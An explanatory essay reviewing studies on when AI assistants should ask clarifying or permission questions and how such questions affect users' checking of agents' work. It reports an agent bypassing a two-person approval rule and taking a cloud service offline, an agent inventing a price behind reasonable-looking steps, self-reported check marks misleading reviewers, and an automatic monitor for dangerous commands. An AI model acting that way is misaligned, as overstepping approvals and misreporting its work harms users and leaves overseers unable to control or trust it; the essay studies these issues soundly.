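When an assistant asks a clarifying question, it identifies what is unclear in the request, and the user only has to answer. The student whose essay came back as a summary had to discover for herself that "shorter" could mean two things, and then say which one she meant. If the assistant had asked whether she wanted a summary or the whole essay in fewer words, she could have answered in seconds and skipped two failed attempts.

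A user with one meaning in mind often can't see that her words allow another, but only she can say which she meant, so it makes sense for the assistant to point out the ambiguity and for her to resolve it. To answer, though, she has to read the question, think about it and perhaps look something up. If an agent asks just after she leaves for lunch, it may do nothing until she comes back. Frequent questions may also lead her to approve things without reading them.

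### When a question is worth its cost

Decision theorists call the benefit of learning something before acting the value of information. An assistant can decide whether to ask by the same rule that told the translator when to study her assistant:

*L* × (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) > *c*

As before, *L* is what the user loses if the assistant misunderstands her. The probability that the assistant understands her correctly is p<sub>0</sub> before she answers its question and p<sub>1</sub> after, and *c* is what she loses by being asked.

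Suppose a request has two possible readings, with chances of 70% and 30%. A wrong guess wastes 40 minutes of the user's time, and a question takes two. If the assistant guesses the likelier reading, the user loses 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes on average. A question that settles the matter saves those 12 minutes, so it is worth asking. If the chances are 97% and 3%, asking isn't worthwhile, because it saves only 1.2 minutes on average, less than the two minutes it takes.

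| | Chance the best guess is right | Minutes lost if wrong | Minutes a question saves on average | Worth two minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 0.70 | 40 | 12 | Yes |
| Nearly clear request | 0.97 | 40 | 1.2 | No |
| Nearly clear request, long job | 0.97 | 400 | 12 | Yes |
| Unclear request, quick job | 0.70 | 4 | 1.2 | No |

If a misreading would waste 40 minutes, a question is worth asking when the chance of a misreading is above 5%. If it would waste 400 minutes, the threshold is 0.5%, so an agent that works for hours should ask about doubts that a chat assistant can ignore. For a quick job, it is usually better to guess and let the user object.

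These figures hold only if the user's answer is always right. If she is right only 80% of the time, the unclear request still has a 20% chance of going wrong after she answers, and asking saves four minutes instead of 12. If she is right 70% of the time, asking saves nothing, because the assistant could have done as well by guessing.

The assistant may also have easier options than asking the user. It can look for the answer in her files, produce both versions if they are short, or state its assumption and carry on, as OpenAI recommends when a wrong guess would do little harm.

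The rule doesn't help an assistant that doesn't notice the second reading. If it is 99% sure that the student wants a summary, it will calculate that asking would save her only 24 seconds, so it won't ask. An assistant that rarely asks may therefore be overconfident rather than reluctant to ask, and telling it to ask more often won't teach it which of its guesses are likely to be wrong.

### Asking what someone wants and asking permission

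*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats missing information and missing permission as separate reasons for an agent to ask, because an agent can need permission even when it has every fact. An agent that doesn't know which of two files called final_report.pdf the user means needs a fact. An agent that knows which file to delete may still need the user's approval if it can't undo the deletion. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to clean up the generated files in her Downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where she can restore it for 30 days, but the same request may not give it permission to delete the thumbnail permanently.

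The rule above explains part of the difference. The agent can multiply the chance that the user would object by what she would lose, and she loses much more when she can't get the file back. But permission also depends on authority. A clerk who is certain that his manager would approve a payment may still have to ask her, because the decision is hers.

Agents often mix the two kinds of question. Pochampally gave a fixed reply, "Yes, go ahead with that action," to 227 questions from agents. Of these, 120 simply asked for permission, and the agent acted after 117 of them. The other 107 offered an alternative, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for information. After a "yes" to a question about timing, the agent acted only a third of the time. This is sensible if the agent had asked whether to send something now or tomorrow, since "yes" doesn't answer that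 question.

### How training discouraged questions

Early chat assistants hardly ever asked for clarification. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took conversations in which one person taught, supported or tried to persuade another, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each point. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.77% of their messages, compared with 0.57% for GPT-3.5 in the same role. People giving emotional support asked in 3.05% of their messages, while GPT-3.5 never asked in that role.

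Shaikh and colleagues suspected that preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of reply that raters choose over another, discourages questions. In one synthetic set of such choices, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. The longer they trained a small open model on this set, the less the timing of its clarifying questions matched that of people's. The evidence about clarification is thin, because the model asked for it in less than 1% of its messages both before and after training, and the preference data counts included questions of every kind.

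Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest why raters would prefer a guess to a clarifying question. Raters normally see the conversation so far and compare possible next replies, so they weigh a complete answer against a question without seeing where the question would have led. If most raters think of soccer when they read "football", they will also prefer an answer about soccer to a question about which sport the user meant.

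To fix this, Zhang and colleagues let the conversation run for one more exchange before scoring it. The model asked its question, several simulated users with different meanings in mind replied, and the model answered each one. The question's score was the share of users who got the right answer. Suppose two users mean soccer and two mean American football. A direct answer about soccer scores 50%, while a question that separates the sports can score 100%. If all four mean soccer, both can score 100%, and the direct answer wins because ties were broken in favor of answering directly.

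They tested this on short factual questions. A version of Llama 3 that always answered directly scored 24.8 out of 100. A version that always asked first scored 30.9 when its training was guided by a scorer trained on ratings of single replies, and 36.5 when it was guided by the later outcome. Part of this gain may not carry over to real users, because asking also raised the score on unambiguous questions, from 31.2 to 42.9. The simulated users, unlike real ones, knew the correct answer when they replied, so they may have given clues. The researchers removed replies that contained the answer itself, but not subtler hints.

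Learning when to ask proved harder. A version that could choose whether to ask did so 57% of the time and scored 29.1. Llama 2 scored 24.3 when it chose when to ask, compared with 23.4 when it asked the same number of questions at random moments.

This method rewards the result of a single exchange, but the same idea could apply to a whole conversation, in which a second question builds on the answer to the first. *Asking What Matters* (2026) focuses instead on what the model asks about. It measures which kinds of missing information affect whether a programming task succeeds, then trains a model to ask about those.

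### How often current assistants ask

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models as web-browsing agents on 74 tasks. Some tasks required finding information, and others required an action such as booking a stay or sending an email. A language model played users such as retirees and managers with a deadline. Each simulated user put the task in their own words, often leaving something out, and would answer up to five questions. The agents' average completion score was 0.689 with the original instructions and 0.441 with the users' versions.

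| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Questions | Share about something the user had omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | 158 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | 122 | 27% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | 96 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.0% | 31.2% | 65 | 42% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | 64 | 23% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | 55 | 36% |
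| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.3% | 16.7% | 31 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% | 9 | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 9 | 33% |

Every model asked more on action tasks, even though users left out more on information tasks. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked in more than 5% of the information runs. Astra asked the most questions, but only about 24 of them concerned something the user had omitted, compared with about 33 of Opus 5.5's.

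Of all 609 questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about neither. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably requests for permission. On action tasks, agents asked in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to confirm, compared with 16% of runs where the user told them to act.

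Models also ask for permission less often than their stated judgments suggest. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most of the models were a little older than those in the table. He then gave them the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked for permission less often when carrying out the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5% to 4.2%.

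This doesn't necessarily mean the models were careless, because the judging and working versions differed in several ways. The models judged actions that Pochampally had written but chose their own when working, and a model that moves a file to the Trash has less reason to ask than one that is about to delete it for good. The reply formats also differed, and the instructions for the working version never mentioned permission. Pochampally says he can't tell from his data which difference mattered.

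His benchmark is weaker evidence about how often models should ask. The scenarios are short and invented, and the human standard comes from three computer science students who agreed only moderately. A crude keyword rule, which he wrote after seeing the scenarios, matched the students' majority more often than eight of the ten models did. Twenty-four pairs of scenarios were meant to differ only in what was at stake or whether the action was reversible, but 13 of them also differed in some other way.

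With an explicit written policy, three of the models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. A user could therefore tell an agent to ask before it deletes anything permanently, and in simple cases it probably would. But she would have to foresee the problem herself, which a clarifying question should spare her from doing.

Coding agents vary widely in how often they ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 descriptions of real software problems and on vaguer versions, written by GPT-4o, that left out most of the detail. The instructions encouraged questions to different degrees. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the agents almost never asked any. When told it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the vague problems and 8% of the clear ones. When told that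 questions were critical to success, it asked on 82% and 3%. With the same strong encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked on more than 90% of both, so it hardly distinguished between them, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

The vague versions were probably easier to recognize than vague reports from real users. Real reports tend to include more error messages and code snippets, so they can look complete when they aren't.

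Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data from real users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons it stopped were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to get test results or other diagnostic information (21%)
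- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to get passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

About half of these stops therefore concerned what the user wanted, if choices between approaches count, and about a tenth concerned permission. Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and the data end in early 2026, before the current models. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong moment, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

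### Whether asking improved the results

The obvious way to find out whether questions help is to compare runs in which the agent asked with runs in which it didn't. This can give the wrong answer if harder tasks prompt more questions. Suppose a question raises the chance of success by ten percentage points on every task, and an agent asks mostly when a task is hard:

| | Succeeded after asking | Succeeded without asking |
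|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Hard tasks | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All tasks | 33 of 90 (37%) | 76 of 110 (69%) |

Questions help with both kinds of task, but the totals make them seem very harmful. The real agents in the experiment by Li and colleagues similarly asked more often on tasks that also failed with the original instructions. For action tasks, they asked in 31% of runs if the original had failed and 26% if it had succeeded. For information tasks, the figures were 7.5% and 2.9%. Claude Code also asks more about complex tasks, which would distort a comparison of its sessions in the same way.

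Comparing runs of the same task removes some of this distortion. Li and colleagues did this and found that runs in which the assistant asked a question went better for four models and worse for five. But one user may describe the same task more vaguely than another, and a vague description can both prompt a question and make failure more likely.

They therefore reran GPT-6 Astra on the same requests and required it to ask at least one question before acting. On the users' versions, its completion score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could easily be chance, and it took 9.5 more steps per run. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, the score fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five runs that had succeeded now failed, and one that had failed now succeeded.

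In all five, the simulated user's answer added a condition that wasn't in the instructions, and the agent followed it. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. The run with the original instructions, in which the agent didn't ask, succeeded.

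Unstated requirements were also a fairly small part of the problem. In 17.1% of the cases where a user's version scored lower than the original, the loss came solely from things the user hadn't said. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user did say and still got some of it wrong. Even when the agent asked about a requirement the user had left out, it then met that requirement in only 10 of 33 cases on information tasks, and in 14 of 20 on action tasks.

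Vijayvargiya and colleagues got much better results by making questions compulsory. All six of their models solved significantly more of the vague problems when they had to ask, with gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on these problems reached 89% of its rate with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1's reached 54%. But the conditions were nearly ideal for asking questions. The vague versions lacked details that the agents badly needed, and the simulated user answered only from the full description, saying "I don't have that information" when it didn't contain the answer. The simulated user could even say which files needed changing, which many real users wouldn't know.

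The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and learned nearly as much as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user would be unlikely to know. An agent can reread code without taking up the user's time, so the best questions are about things that only the user can tell it, such as what she saw on the screen when the program failed.

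Both experiments forced agents to ask, so neither measured the value of the questions agents choose to ask. To measure that, researchers could let an agent decide when to ask, then answer a random half of its questions and reply to the rest with "use your judgment". The difference in results would show how much the answers helped, and the researchers could compare that benefit with the time real users took to answer.

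## How clarifying questions change the user's checking

An assistant can ask a sensible question, get a clear reply, and still give an answer that is wrong about something else. The user then has to catch the mistake. If she checks less carefully because the assistant asked, the question has taken up her time and also made her more likely to miss the mistake.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, looked for this drawback in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant used a simulated assistant for three everyday decisions, drawn from six that included buying earbuds and finding an apartment in Chicago. Another of the six was to choose a smart lock and arrange for a neighbor to get in and look after the cat. The brief listed three firm requirements: the lock had to include a keypad, installation had to happen within a week, and the neighbor needed access on all eleven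 days of her visits. Each requirement had a related preference that the brief left open, such as whether to install the lock oneself or pay someone to do it.

All participants sent the same prewritten request. The assistant answered half of them without asking anything, but first asked the other half about two of the three preferences, then followed their choices. For any preference it hadn't asked about, it picked an option at random. The researchers prepared all the paragraphs in advance, so both groups read answers of about the same length and structure.

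Each participant got one answer that met every requirement and two answers that each broke one requirement. The faults never contradicted a preference the participant had just expressed. For example, someone who had chosen to fit the lock herself might read that she should do so, but also that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so she could catch the fault by comparing the two. She then either accepted the whole answer or marked the paragraphs she wanted changed and wrote a request.

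| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time deciding what to do about it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change to suit a preference | 19% | 11% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Participants who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood them better. They felt less need to double-check its answers, though their general trust in it was not significantly higher.

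People who had just weighed up two of the choices already knew the options, which could explain why they spent less time reading about them. But familiarity doesn't explain why they accepted more faults. The participants were not unusually careless by their own account, since 143 of the 180 said that they always or often compared options and checked details themselves when using AI.

### A lower bar for every answer

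Participants accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones, by 22 percentage points without clarifying questions and 24 points with them. They accepted both kinds more often with questions, but were not clearly worse at telling them apart. The estimated change in the gap is rough; if we assume the judgments are independent, the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 19.

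Some of the extra acceptance was also reasonable, because the answers fit participants' preferences better and so needed less revision. Requests for revisions to suit a preference fell by 8 points, while acceptance of all answers, correct and faulty, rose by 14 points, from 46% to 60%. If all the missing requests became acceptances, better fit would account for a little over half of the rise.

That is still no reason to accept a bracket that arrives a week late. However, some people in the group without questions sent back faulty answers because they disliked the choices, without having spotted the fault, so the group's lower acceptance rate makes it look more vigilant than it was. A fairer measure is whether participants kept the faulty paragraph. They kept it 57% of the time without questions and 66% with them, which was not a significant difference. They named the fault in their requests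 38% of the time without questions and 30% with them, which was also not significant. The experiment may have been too small to detect real differences of this size.

Whether a lower bar for accepting answers is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how serious its mistakes are. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were faulty. Suppose instead that one in ten is faulty, and that acceptance rates rise by the same amounts. Out of 1,000 answers, users will accept 135 more correct ones and 13 more faulty ones. If sending an answer back takes two minutes, accepting the extra correct answers saves 270 minutes. Users therefore save time overall unless each extra faulty answer wastes more than about 21 minutes. That may be worthwhile when choosing earbuds. But if an agent's mistakes waste 400 minutes each, the 13 extra faulty answers would waste 5,200 minutes.

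This calculation leaves out the main reason for asking questions, which is that the assistant should then misread its user less often. Zheng and colleagues kept the number of faults the same in both groups, so their experiment measures how questions change the user's checking, but not how many faults the questions prevent.

### Faults in the matters the assistant had asked about

The averages hide a large difference within the group that answered questions. For each of these participants, one fault was in a matter the assistant had asked about and the other was in the matter it hadn't.

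| | Accepted the whole answer | Kept the faulty paragraph | Named the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| Questions, fault in another matter | 43% | 59% | 37% |
| Questions, fault in a matter asked about | 60% | 72% | 23% |

Participants checked less after the assistant asked clarifying questions, and nearly all of the drop was in the matters they had discussed with it. They caught faults in other matters about as often as when the assistant asked nothing, even though they read the answers faster. The faults in the discussed matters weren't harder to spot, because each fault was in a discussed matter for some participants and an undiscussed one for others.

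So the stable gap in acceptance between correct and faulty answers is slightly misleading. Participants accepted correct answers only 16 points more often than faulty ones when the fault lay in something the assistant had asked about, compared with 33 points when it lay elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a matter feels settled once the assistant has asked about it and visibly used the reply. Between people, such an exchange is normally good evidence of understanding. Here, it showed only that the assistant understood the participant's preference for fitting the lock herself, not that it had checked the delivery date. The other is that a paragraph matching the reader's own choice looks well thought out, whether or not anyone asked her about it.

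The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked about preferences from the effect of getting an answer that fits them, because the assistant fitted its answers only to the preferences it had asked about. Researchers could separate the two by adding a third group. They would survey these people's preferences a week earlier, and the assistant would then give them fitted answers without asking any questions. If this group also overlooked faults in the parts that suited them, a fitted answer would be enough to cause the problem, and assistants that remember their users' preferences would cause it too.

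Some participants seem to have noticed a problem and let it pass. At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked whether the participant had noticed it. People who said they had noticed still kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. People who said they had only suspected something kept it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). People can easily claim a suspicion after hearing the answer, so these figures are uncertain. But if they are roughly right, vague doubts rarely led to a request.

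Nobody in the experiment had to use the lock, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money. On the other hand, the faults were relatively easy to find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error, which people could catch only by opening the assistant's sources. Participants also rated the questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, whereas in tests by Li and colleagues, about half of agents' questions were about something the user had already said. Users who have to repeat themselves might well become more suspicious and check more.

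### Checking what an agent has done

An agent makes many choices that it never asks about, and its user has to find the bad ones in a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots as it works.

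In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. The most common error was that the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. This happened six times, and three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

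Participants liked the agent's clarifying questions and wanted more of them, ideally grouped into one interruption. But an agent can't ask about every assumption without annoying the user, so it will always make some without telling them.

In the second study, participants looked at tasks the agent had finished and judged whether its answers were right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's steps looked reasonable. Reasonable steps are weak evidence of a right answer, because the agent can visit the right website, look for the right price and then make up a price.

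Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users about times when they had accepted AI output without properly evaluating it. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, and when the system had been doing well. One said that after seeing that the system was doing a good job, "then I become mindless". Sometimes users chose to check less, and sometimes they realized only later that they had. Another participant pointed out that a long exchange with an AI can be just as mindless as a short one if the user only says "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

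The team then had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the compulsory tests didn't reveal. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill, but ignored them. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. The researchers traced how far people got in 71 attempts at such tasks:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
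|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something that this task in particular depended on | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. Almost everyone did some checking, but many only reran the example they had been given or told the agent to "check" its work. To find the billing defect, participants had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund to see whether the balance came to zero. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures that had a rating.

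Seeing the agent fail helped participants fix hidden defects, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure. When the agent got one task right in between, they fixed only one of 11. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so the evidence that the effect fades is weak.

These studies suggest that keeping a user busy doesn't ensure that she checks the assistant's work. Answering a clarifying question makes her think about what she wants, and a good question may make her think hard. But answering doesn't make her compare the result with her requirements, although she may feel that she has done her share.

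### Approval fatigue

Agents also interrupt their users to ask for permission, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

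Anthropic was arguing for a product change that replaced most of these requests with an automatic check. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. If people who click fast get through more requests, part of the decline could also reflect who was still being tested late in a session. Even so, a refusal rate of 17% early in a session is very low, so fatigue within the session can't be the whole problem.

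Some requests are also impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that the user's review contributed to the trouble in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which the study attributes to the burden of answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request left out information the user needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so reading the request carefully doesn't help the user judge it.

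An approval step also protects nobody if the agent can bypass it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes how Amazon's Kiro agent, which had inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

An assistant can make fewer requests if users set rules in advance. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these exceeded the user's request, such as reading her bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for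 four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model referred some | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask first, so the rules weren't too permissive. The agent did ask, and users personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

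Fatigue can't easily explain this, since the group with the most requests approved the smallest share. Perhaps people felt they had already taken a precaution by choosing "ask", so the later decision seemed less important. That would resemble the smart lock case, where an earlier exchange made people less critical of what followed. But Yan's data can't show why people approved more. The agent never asked about actions people had ruled out with "never", which may have raised the approval rate for the remaining requests, though the overall blocking rate doesn't have this problem. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rule-writers still differed significantly from the group asked to approve everything, but not from the group with the model.

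It is also debatable how many of these approvals were mistakes, since a user has the authority to approve something she didn't originally request. All 31 rule-writers whom the agent asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and many may have been glad of the call. Approvals that went against people's own earlier judgment are more worrying. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an agent should ever do certain things. When the agent later asked rule-writers about actions they had said it should never take, they approved 24 of 56.

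Approvals are therefore an unreliable guide to what people want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle such requests. How closely the practitioners checked depended on time pressure and trust as well as on the risk of the action. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that tools shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. An agent that learned from a tired user's approvals would conclude that she is happy with nearly everything, just as the machine in Lang and Forré's account could conclude that a reviewer doesn't mind security flaws she never saw.

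Users who approve fewer steps can still supervise the agent closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often. They seem to have moved from answering the agent's requests to stepping in when they see something odd. This can work if they are watching and the problem is visible before it does damage.

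### Ways to keep users checking

The simplest remedy is to put the user's requirements next to the answer, but this was not enough in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. All participants had the list in view, and they still accepted between 39% and 60% of faulty answers, depending on the group and the fault. They might have accepted more without it.

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a more elaborate version. Participants saw the agent's record along with each requirement, marked with a green check, a yellow question mark or a red cross to show whether the agent had met it. They also saw the assumptions the agent had made, and could click on any item to see the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record, and half of the answers were wrong.

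The new display cut the average time people took to spot a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. When they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

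The check marks may be to blame, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the user saw a green check mark. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a real improvement in accuracy, but it is still a good reason to worry about any display in which the agent judges its own work. It might be better to show what the agent found and let the user judge whether it meets the requirement. For example, "Install within 7 days" next to "bracket arrives in 14 days" is hard to misread. None of these studies tested a display like that.

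Zheng and colleagues offer some untested proposals. An interface could show which points the questions had settled and which remained open. They warn that marking a whole topic as "covered" could make matters worse, and the green check marks suggest that they are right. The assistant could also check its own work more thoroughly on the points it had asked about, since it can predict that its user is likely to check those less carefully.

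Their third proposal is for the assistant to ask the user a question after its answer as well as before it, so that she rechecks her requirements. They cite earlier research in which making people stop and think reduced their reliance on bad advice, although people liked it less. The wording would matter a great deal, because she can click "yes" to "Does this plan meet your deadline?" without looking, as people do with permission requests, but she has to find the date to answer "On what date will the lock be working?" Such questions would become tiresome if they came with every small purchase, such as earbuds, so they are probably best saved for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

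An assistant may also help by asking for approval less often and about larger things. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its requests for permission, so they evidently don't approve everything out of habit. But plans may give people more to disagree with, and nobody has shown that users catch more of the serious faults in plans than in permission requests.

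The remedy with the strongest results is to have another program do the checking. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment, including 800 that the testers had approved. If the testers and the program had both reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, only six more than the program caught alone. To judge the program's value, we would need to know how many harmless commands it blocks, since a program that refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

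A similar check could have caught the late bracket, because the deadline and the delivery date were both on record. The check would need to be somewhat independent of the assistant, or it might repeat the same misreading of the evidence. It also wouldn't show whether the user would mind losing her old keys if she had never mentioned them. Programs could sensibly compare answers with everything the user has said, so that she can focus on checking for things she hasn't mentioned.
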